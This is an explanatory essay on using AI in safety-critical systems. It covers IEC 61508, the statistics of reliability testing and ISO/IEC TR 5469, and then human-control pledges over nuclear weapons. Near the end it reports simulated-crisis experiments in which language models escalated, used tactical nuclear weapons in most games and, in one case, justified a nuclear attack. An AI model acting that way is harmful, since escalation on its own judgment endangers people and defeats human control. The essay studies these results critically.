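Engineers who protect industrial plants had rules on AI long before the AI Act. Under the Act, a company may use AI as a safety component in a water or gas supply if it meets the high-risk requirements, but a safety engineer deciding whether to accept that component would usually start from IEC 61508. The standard does not forbid AI, although many people believe it does. There are good reasons for its cautious approach, some of them mathematical.

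### A shutdown valve on a pressure vessel

Suppose a chemical plant feeds gas into a vessel that can burst if the pressure gets too high. A control system normally keeps the pressure steady. In case it fails, a separate sensor measures the pressure, and a separate computer closes the inlet valve if the reading exceeds a limit. Closing the valve is a *safety function*, an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on such functions working.

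The owner has to decide how reliable this function must be. If the pressure would rise dangerously about once a year, and the owner will accept a burst no more than once in 2,000 years, the function may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005. That limit covers the sensor, the computer and the valve together, because the vessel is unprotected if any of them fails.

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text for engineering students, gives the bands:

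| Level | Probability of failure per demand (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

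The valve function therefore needs SIL 3. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think nobody can build and run a function to that standard, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

Valves stick and sensors drift roughly at random, and maintenance records show how often. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when an input triggers a mistake in its design, and every copy fails in the same way. Lundteigen points out that the failure probabilities don't cover every kind of failure, so each SIL also comes with requirements for how engineers work, such as which programming languages and checks they use. For software, these requirements matter more than the probabilities, and AI appears in one of the lists of requirements.

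### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

Part 3 of the standard covers software. Its Annex A grades techniques at each SIL, from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended", with a dash meaning no recommendation for or against. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that AI has a dash at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at any higher level.

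ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety systems, gives the row's full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Nearby rows cover error-detecting codes, retrying an operation after a fault, and graceful degradation, which are all ways for a running system to cope with faults. Part 7 of the standard, which describes each technique, is favourable to this one. Analog Devices quotes it as suggesting that AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

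On a plain reading, the entry covers AI that corrects faults while the system runs. A neural network that reads the pressure and decides whether to close the valve does not correct faults, so the entry does not literally cover it.

Engineers often read the entry more broadly. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, treat it as a statement about AI in general, and Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. A reasonable argument supports the broad reading. Annex C of Part 3 lists properties that AI may make harder to achieve, including correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, predictability and testability. If those are worries when AI repairs faults, they are at least as serious when AI makes the safety decision.

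The railway software standard EN 50716 does use the broad scope. Its row, as quoted in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, reads "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and doesn't mention fault correction.

On either reading, the entry in IEC 61508 is not a ban. Under Annex A, a designer who uses a "not recommended" technique should explain why during safety planning, with reference to Annex C, and agree the reasons with the assessor. A designer who omits a "highly recommended" technique should do the same. For the valve, the designer would have to explain how they know that the network meets its specification and will behave predictably, and the assessor could reject the explanation.

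This makes the entry a conditional permission, since a developer could in principle satisfy the assessor with a better system or better evidence. The rest of Part 3 is probably a bigger obstacle. It calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement through the design and check the code against it. They can do this for the program that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour comes from many learned numbers, no single one of which corresponds to a requirement. A designer who justified the row on AI would still have to deal with the other rows. Sovrano and Masetti's phrase "practically forbid" is therefore a fair description of the standard's effect, even though its text does not forbid AI.

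It can also be unclear whether a standard that never mentions AI allows its use. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, did not mention AI when two sources examined it. Sovrano and Masetti inferred that it allows AI, while Analog Devices inferred that the cautious guidance in IEC 61508 would apply instead. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the official edition of TR 5469, mentions outright bans in other standards but does not name those standards.

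Engineers once had similar doubts about all software. Before the 1980s, plants built their shutdown logic from electromechanical relays. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists objected that software was harder to understand and verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that people could change it too easily. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, came out of the effort to use such controllers safely. Caution about AI could fade in the same way, but engineers overcame the earlier doubts with methods for specifying, reading and checking code, and these methods work poorly on a trained network.

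### How many tests are enough

An alternative to inspecting the network is to test it until the results show that it is reliable. Whether this can work depends on how low the failure probability has to be.

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of what happened on other demands. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without failing is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to show with confidence *c* that the failure probability is below *p* needs a run of successes so long that a system failing with probability *p* or more would achieve it with probability at most $1-c$. Solving for *n* gives:

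$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.1, the upper limit of SIL 1, takes 44 demands without a failure. SIL 2 takes 459, SIL 3 takes about 4,600, and SIL 4, whose limit is 0.0001, takes about 46,000.

At one real demand a year, the SIL 4 test would take 46,000 years. A simulator that produced one demand a minute would finish it in 32 days, so testing at this level is feasible if the simulated demands are realistic.

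Even software with a true failure probability of 0.00001 per demand, ten times better than required, has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 46,000 demands. If it fails once and the tester leaves the fault in place, the test must be extended to about 66,000 demands in total, with no further failure. If the tester repairs the fault, the result is a new program, and a cautious assessor would restart the count from zero.

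For functions that work continuously, testers count failure-free hours instead of demands. A system with a constant failure rate of λ per hour runs for *t* hours without failing with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so showing that the rate is below λ with confidence *c* takes $t = -\ln(1-c)/\lambda$ failure-free hours. Showing fewer than one failure in a billion hours at 95 percent confidence takes about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. One failure in a billion hours is the lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 band and the usual target in civil aviation for failures that could destroy an aircraft.

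In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded from this kind of arithmetic that testing could not establish such figures. They also rejected extrapolating from how quickly testers find and fix bugs, because at these failure rates, collecting enough data would also take far too long.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently, their failure probabilities would multiply and the combined probability would be tiny. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long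 as testing one ultra-reliable program.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate (formally, a uniform prior over all rates) and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is $t/(t+s)$. Ten years without a failure therefore give only a 50% chance that the next ten will also be free of failures.

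An engineer with good reasons to trust the software before testing it can claim higher reliability, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such reasons, including a careful development process and experience with similar products, and thought each could add only modest confidence.

The two 1993 papers were about conventional software, but the formula works the same way for a neural network. Engineers can supplement tests of ordinary code with inspection and analysis. They have much less to add for a trained network, so the argument for its safety has to depend mostly on tests. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that using statistical evidence in this way for safety software is controversial.

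### What learned systems do to the assumptions

The formula only works if the test demands are representative, which means each kind of demand turns up about as often in the tests as in real use. This is fairly easy to achieve for the pressure valve, because a pressure reading can cross a limit in only a limited number of ways. But engineers have little reason to use machine learning there. They want it for tasks like spotting a person near a dangerous machine, where the conditions are too varied for anyone to write down, so nobody can be sure that the tests reflect them.

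Conditions can also change after the tests. TR 5469 gives the example of a technician replacing a sensor with a newer model that has a different bias voltage. The network then receives inputs unlike those it learned from, and its earlier tests were run under conditions that no longer hold.

Ordinary programs also fail on unexpected inputs, but a reviewer can read the code, see where its behaviour changes and add extra tests there. Reviewers can't do this with trained software, and the amendment in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* concludes that nobody can know how much of the software's behaviour the tests have covered.

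Another problem is that successive images from a camera are nearly identical, so 46,000 images from one afternoon may amount to only a few independent tests. If the network fails to recognise a worker in a reflective jacket, it will probably keep failing for as long as the worker stays in view. Identical machines in the same factory would make the same mistake.

The formula also holds only if the software stays the same. A system that keeps learning in service gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, as ISO/IEC warns. Developers can avoid this by freezing the network after training, but every later update makes it uncertain how much of the old evidence still applies.

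Finally, testers have to know the right answer, as they do for the valve. If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian on a road, someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian. TR 5469 gives the example of a person in a wheelchair, whom the specification might miss. A test suite written from that specification would miss the same case, so the network could pass every test and still be unsafe.

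### Three alternatives to exclusion

TR 5469 is the main attempt to find a place for AI in functional safety. It is guidance, with no binding requirements. ISO/IEC set out three arrangements in it: AI inside the safety function, a conventional safety function protecting equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing the function. The report divides these further into usage levels, shown here with the pressure vessel as an illustration:

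| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | Decides whether to close the valve |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making such decisions | Checks whether the pressure sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Generates the logic that closes the valve |
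| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | Controls the gas feed |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Forecasts gas prices on a separate computer |

The committee combined these levels with three classes of technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a linear formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand. Class II is AI that also needs methods beyond those standards, which engineers can identify. Class III is AI for which nobody knows sufficient methods. Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III, although the software libraries that run them can be Class I.

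TR 5469 offers no accepted route for Class III at any usage level from A1 to C, though it specifies that this was the position "at the time of publication". The restriction is based on performance that can be demonstrated. A Class III network might already be extremely reliable, but it would not move into Class II until someone found a way to show that it was.

Putting a conventional safety function around the AI is probably the most useful of the three arrangements. An AI controller could run the gas feed for maximum output while the simple sensor and valve stand by. The AI can still affect safety, because the frequency of bursts equals the frequency of dangerous pressure rises times the probability that the valve function fails. If the AI runs the vessel closer to its limit and causes ten dangerous rises a year instead of one, a valve function that fails once in 2,000 demands would allow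 a burst every 200 years on average. The engineer therefore has to limit how often the AI creates demands or make the valve function more reliable.

This arrangement needs a simple way to recognise danger and a simple way to make things safe. A pressure vessel has both, but a self-driving car in traffic often has neither, because recognising danger may require machine vision and stopping suddenly can cause a crash. AI can therefore be kept out of the safety function with little loss in a chemical plant, but doing so may be close to impossible on the road.

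A human supervisor does not always solve this problem. TR 5469 describes a driver who cannot see black ice, does not understand why the autonomous car is going so slowly, and takes over.

Sovrano and Masetti argue that caution about AI has a drawback, because AI could make infrastructure cleaner and more efficient. They are right, but many of their examples do not require AI to perform the safety function. Chemical companies could use AI to diagnose the health of a plant, and railways could use it to control the heaters that keep track switches free of ice, while conventional equipment provided the protection. Usage level C even includes AI that reduces risk further, if the plant is acceptably safe without it. For example, a neural network could warn of a dangerous pressure rise before the sensor reached its limit.

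### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

Ladkin objects that TR 5469's description of AI does not fit adaptive control, one of the earliest uses of neural networks in safety-critical systems. In NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter, a neural network adjusted the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces so that the pilot could keep flying normally after damage, and the network continued to learn during the flight.

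The report Ladkin quotes describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it, for instance to make a prediction. The algorithm has no safety role, so existing standards can often cover it. But an adaptive controller contains a neural network and sends commands directly to the aircraft. A wrong command can cause a crash, so engineers cannot treat the controller as a routine software library. Ladkin adds that the report does not define "model" or "algorithm".

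Part of this criticism seems to apply to an earlier wording. BIS's published text refers to a model and its parameters, which describes a neural controller reasonably well, and the official edition defines "AI model". Ladkin's main conclusion still holds for controllers that learn in flight. They fall outside the scheme because the classification table allows training only before deployment at every usage level from A1 to C.

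### What the revised standards would change

A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is turning TR 5469 into a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements and Part 3 examples. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, leaving several steps before publication.

IEC 61508 is also under revision. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers Class I software, and Class II software if developers also meet the requirements of TS 22440, but not Class III software. If the final text keeps this scope, the standard will replace a narrow warning about fault correction with conditional permission for some AI and no route to compliance for the rest. The boundary would also be clearer, because developers could no longer argue to an assessor that a Class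 III system deserved an exception under the standard.

National committees finished voting on the draft of Part 3, which covers software, in May 2025. Part 2, which covers hardware, had reached the formal approval stage at IEC by 29 May 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition, but it also dates the committee vote a year later than the vote on Part 3 took place, so its dates may be unreliable. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published. Sovrano and Masetti had expected the standard to be revised or replaced by 2024.

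Railway engineers are moving more cautiously. In April 2026 CENELEC, the European body responsible for EN 50716, circulated a draft amendment to the standard. According to iTeh Standards, the draft leaves the recommendations on AI unchanged, on the grounds that methods for verifying machine learning are still immature. It also clarifies that the table containing the AI entry is not directly applicable to support tools, so a developer may use AI to draft test cases for signalling software without breaching that entry.

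### A reactor with a backup that contains no software

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which started up in 1995, has two separate systems for shutting down its reactor. The primary protection system runs on software. The secondary system is hard-wired with magnetic logic elements, has no programmable parts, and protects against the most likely faults.

The testing formula shows the advantage of this design. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant needs its protection to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. Showing this directly at 99 percent confidence would take about 46 million failure-free tests. If one system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, another at most once in 1,000, and the two fail independently, then together they meet the target, and testing them separately takes about 51,000 demands. (The confidence in the combined figure is slightly lower, since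 both test results have to be right.)

The second system contains no software because its failures must be independent of the first system's. Two programs may share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson found, but a hard-wired circuit cannot have a programming error. Both systems could still share a wrong assumption about how the reactor behaves, so using different technology makes independence more plausible but does not guarantee it.

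Sizewell B's designers therefore used software in the primary system but excluded it from the backup. Better software in the primary system would not by itself justify putting software in the backup, since the backup is useful because it is different. The exclusion is still based on performance, because the backup would be unnecessary if someone could show that the primary system was reliable enough alone. The same design would suit a plant that wanted to use AI in its main protection system, with a conventional backup that relied on no learned components.

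### AI that writes proofs about ordinary software

AI can also help with safety software without becoming part of it, for example by writing machine-checkable proofs that ordinary programs have certain properties. Experts can write such proofs by hand, but verifying even seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

In formal verification, someone states a property in precise logical terms. For the valve, the property might be that the program always sends the command to close within a tenth of a second of a reading above the limit. The AI writes a proof that the program has this property, and a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. A network controlling the valve could cause an explosion by failing once, whereas an AI writing proofs could fail at 99 attempts out of 100 and waste computing time without endangering anyone.

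A proof also avoids the testing formula's assumptions that the tests are representative and independent, because it covers every input to which the property applies, however rare. A neural network would benefit from such a proof too, but TR 5469 describes formal proof as hardly possible for a whole AI application.

A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error is useful, but it does not show that the program does what its users need. A proof about the valve software would not help if the valve stuck or an engineer had entered the wrong pressure limit. A person also has to check that the formal property expresses the real requirement, particularly if an AI also wrote the property.

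Progress in AI could therefore strengthen the case for keeping AI out of some safety functions. If an AI can produce a proof for conventional valve software in a few days, a designer who wants to use a neural network instead has to explain to the assessor why the plant should accept weaker evidence. The designer probably has no good explanation if the task is as simple as comparing a pressure reading with a limit, but may have one if the task is recognising a person near a machine, because nobody can write a conventional program for that.

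## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

Nobody can test a decision to use nuclear weapons thousands of times before relying on it, as a safety engineer can with a shutdown valve, and no international standard specifies how states should build the systems behind such a decision. States have made pledges instead, and seven of the nine with nuclear weapons have declared some form of support for human control over their use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects these statements and finds "a broad but loose consensus". It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

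The consensus is loose partly because the pledges cover different parts of the process. A state can promise that a person will give the launch order and still leave most of the work leading up to it to AI.

### Six steps from warning to launch

*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) means the systems and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders, and carry and execute nuclear orders. For a state that believes it is under attack, the process has roughly six steps:

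1. **Detection.** Satellites and radars pick up what may be missile launches.
2. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and who launched it.
3. **Advice.** Advisers present the leader with options.
4. **Decision.** The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons, or doesn't.
5. **Transmission.** Staff send the order to the forces, whose crews check that it is authentic.
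6. **Execution.** The crews launch.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology for part of the first step, detecting and tracking possible launches. The best-known human contribution came at the second step. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Petrov had no power to launch missiles, so a pledge to keep humans in control of the launch decision alone would not have required a human in his job.

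### What each pledge covers

In August 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France made the widest pledge in a joint paper submitted to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". "Informing" covers detection, assessment and advice, while "executing" covers transmitting the order and carrying it out. The pledge does not explicitly cover the decision itself, presumably because the three states assumed that a sovereign decision is a human one.

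The 2022 pledge covers many actions but requires little. The three governments could use AI to merge sensor data, estimate the odds of an attack and draft the options without breaking the pledge, as long as officers were involved. Each government also decides for itself which actions are critical. For the steps before the decision, the pledge is a conditional permission to use AI, because a state can meet the condition by adding a person.

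The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 is much narrower. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which covers only one of the six steps, so a state could automate the other five and still comply. However, American doctrine uses "decision-making" broadly. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the term consists of assessment, review and consultation. An American official could therefore read the statement as covering the second and third steps too, much as Moor's broad sense of deciding includes investigating. Nothing suggests that China reads the statement that way.

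Congress has legislated mainly on how the President's decisions on nuclear use are carried out. Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when staff and crews carry out these decisions. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so having a person who could stop the launch would not be enough. The section does not bar AI from advising the President. It is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and contains no penalty.

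Several states restated their positions for the 2026 NPT review conference. France referred back to its 2022 commitment. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised this for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. Read strictly, the old wording required a person at every critical action, while the new wording might allow a single person somewhere in the process. However, the Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation, and it may be no more than that.

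Russia reported to the conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by the highest military and political leadership. This wording still allows AI to have many other roles. Russia had also told the United Nations in December 2024 that it opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, along with terms such as "traceability" and "explainability", because international law does not define them. The concern about definitions has some merit, but Russia's objection also makes it harder to write more precise terms.

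China's most recent national position, set out in a November 2025 white paper, is that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. This position does not name any step that a person must carry out, so a government could let AI do nearly everything and still name an official who answers for the result.

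| Pledge | Key words | Steps it covers | What it leaves open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | "human political control" | Decision | Most work at the other steps |
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "informing and executing" | All six, for critical actions | Non-critical work, and critical work with a person involved |
| US and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use" | Decision | The other five steps |
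| US Congress, section 1638 | "positive human actions" | Mainly transmission and execution | Detection, assessment and advice |
| China, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" | None named | Any task for which a person is answerable |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decision, perhaps also alerts and deployment | Detection, assessment and advice |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing" | All six | Any share of the work that still leaves a human in the loop |
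| Russia's report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "decisive role" | Probably the decision | Any role short of decisive |
| Pakistan, in reply to a UN resolution | "employment decisions" | Decision | The other five steps |

Pakistan's statement is also weaker than it looks. In it, Pakistan supports the principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it, but in the NPT that phrase means the five recognised powers, which do not include Pakistan. However, Pakistan, like the United States, the United Kingdom and France, did endorse the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the "informing and executing" formula.

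None of these texts is a treaty. The Arms Control Association reports that the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major ones are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

### Perimeter: a machine that chose who could launch

The Soviet Union built a system in the 1980s that makes a good test of these wordings. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Perimeter, or Dead Hand, as a way to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the leadership. The journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) fills in the sequence:

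1. In a crisis, the leadership gives permission in advance by switching the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the high command.
4. If it finds explosions and no contact, launch authority passes to a small duty crew in a bunker.
5. The crew can fire command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country.

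According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. The machine therefore assessed the situation, and a person made the last decision. A modern version with AI in place of the old sensor logic would be compatible with the Biden–Xi statement, but it would fit badly with the 2022 paper because no person would take part in the assessment. Section 1638 might not apply to an American equivalent, since it concerns the execution of decisions by the President, and there would be no such decision if the President were dead.

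Perimeter determined who had the power to launch, a function that none of the pledges clearly addresses. Moor distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. The crew still made the decision to launch, but they received that power from a machine, at a moment when almost everything they knew about the war would also have come from that machine. It is hard to say how much human control this amounts to. To address the problem, a pledge would have to cover the rules for passing authority from one person to another, as well as the order to launch.

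### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him. "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.

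Bessent described the understanding in three ways that do not quite match. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which covers every military decision. He also said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that the two countries agree that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. These last two versions cover only major actions, and Bessent did not define "major". A nuclear strike would surely count, but a cyberattack on a power grid might not.

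The understanding is much broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it extends to conventional war. It also seems weaker, since a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. An officer who approves a list of targets that software has drawn up is involved, even if the approval is a formality.

China does not appear to have publicly confirmed Bessent's account, and neither government appears to have released an agreed text. In the official Chinese summary of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The summary does not suggest that Trump agreed to this, and it does not mention military action. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither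 side has explained how the understanding will work.

Each government had published its own version of an earlier agreement, from September 2026, that set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which nearly match but differ on what to call the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced an agreement to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout the passage on the dialogue and the channel. The absence of matching texts after Shenzhen suggests that the military understanding is less settled than the September agreement. Trump and Xi could put that understanding in writing when they meet again, which they are due to do in mid-December at the G20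 summit in Miami.

### AI that shapes what commanders believe

The main criticism of all these pledges is that they address the wrong step. In a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026), the retired US Air Force lieutenant general and first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center called the Biden–Xi statement an important starting point. But he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that changes the information around a decision, speeds up the decision cycle and shapes what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

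Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes an earlier warning of Shanahan's, that AI which combines many data sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in the information leaders rely on. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose officers think, before any alarm, that the odds of an attack on a given night are 1 to 10,000. Three sources then report a launch, and each is 100 times more likely to do so if the launch is real than if it isn't. If the sources are independent, the evidence multiplies:

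$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 100 \times 100 \times 100 = 100$$

If the three reports are independent, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of an attack, or about 99 percent. But if all three come from the same faulty satellite, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are 1 to 100, or about 1 percent. A program that misses the shared origin will show the leader 99 percent instead of 1 percent, even though the leader remains free to decide and every pledge about the launch decision is kept.

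A rule about who decides does not correct the error of counting the same evidence twice. Human analysts also make this error, so it does not show that AI is worse than they are. A leader could distrust the figure, but may have only minutes to check it, and people tend to defer to machines.

A harder problem is that much of the relevant AI is outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan says that conventional command systems and surveillance platforms also shape nuclear decisions. The Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran, according to a June 2026 interview in War on the Rocks. If an AI system in a conventional war wrongly reports that the enemy is dispersing its missile launchers, that report may start a nuclear crisis. Even the 2022 pledge on "informing" nuclear decisions probably would not apply to a system that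 nobody built or bought for that purpose.

AI could also make nuclear use more likely even if people make every decision and have accurate information. If AI enabled one state to reliably find another's missile submarines, the second state would have reason to doubt that its forces would survive a first strike. It might then build more weapons or plan to use them earlier in a crisis.

### Replies to Shanahan

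One reply is to widen the pledges to cover "informing" the decision, as the 2022 paper did. This helps more if it keeps people like Petrov in place with their own access to the raw data than if they see only what the software has selected. Categorically excluding AI from all of "informing" looks unworkable, because it would rule out semi-automated detection systems that the nuclear states already depend on.

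AI could make nuclear warnings worse. But it might also process satellite and radar data faster, giving leaders more time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), similarly sees benefits in planning and predictive maintenance, provided that human judgment remains in critical decisions. If AI can reduce false alarms, the objection to using it in detection and assessment depends on how well it performs, which means weighing the errors it prevents against those it introduces.

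Another reply is the fail-safe review, in which a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways that an accident, a false warning or an unauthorised act could lead to nuclear use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Reviewers can examine the whole chain, including the software that merges sensor data, and check whether the three warnings in the example above really have three sources. A state can also conduct a review without an agreement with an adversary. However, the public and other governments learn little about what the review found or whether anyone acted on it.

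The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* goes further and calls for military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. It also recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. This may do the most to address Shanahan's problem, because a leader who doesn't have to respond at once has time to find out that the information was wrong.

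These replies mostly accept AI, with conditions, in the steps that inform the decision. That seems right, because the decision itself is narrow enough for a categorical exclusion to make sense, but nobody has proposed a workable way to keep AI out of everything a leader might hear beforehand.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, reports the best-known early experiment on what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. Eight copies of the same model played eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and three opening situations: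 a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models tended to escalate, even from the neutral start, often in sudden, unpredictable jumps. Most of them rarely launched nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm was the most erratic, and its output justified one nuclear attack roughly on the grounds that it had the weapons and might as well use them. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

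Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

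At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This last finding is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who wants to certify a model as safe, because tests without a deadline would have been misleading.

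The experiments are weaker evidence about real nuclear risk than the 95 percent figure suggests. The models faced no real consequences, and they may have treated the scenario as a story or a strategy game, where nuclear weapons usually get used. Payne's simulation also included accidents that could turn a chosen action into a more severe one. Neither experiment had people play the same game, so neither can show that models are more aggressive than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

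The experiments also don't match the policy question well, because they have a model act as the leader, the one role from which the pledges already exclude it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes this criticism of the King's College work and argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine. The experiments would be more informative if the model advised and a person decided, since Shanahan's concern is how much such advice changes what the person does.

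Even a perfect experiment of this kind could support a prohibition only on grounds of performance, and those grounds would disappear if next year's models showed restraint in every simulated crisis. Someone who thinks that only a person should ever order a nuclear strike needs a reason that would still hold in that case.

### The case for automating a nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make nuclear threats more believable. They regard such automation as incredibly dangerous and warn that states may be tempted by it. The claim that no government would delegate a launch assumes that delegation has no such advantage.

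Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons against any country that helps. Britain would lose *C* by abandoning Estonia and *L* in a nuclear strike, and it thinks that Russia would carry out the threat with probability *p*. On a simple calculation, Britain backs down if

$$pL > C$$

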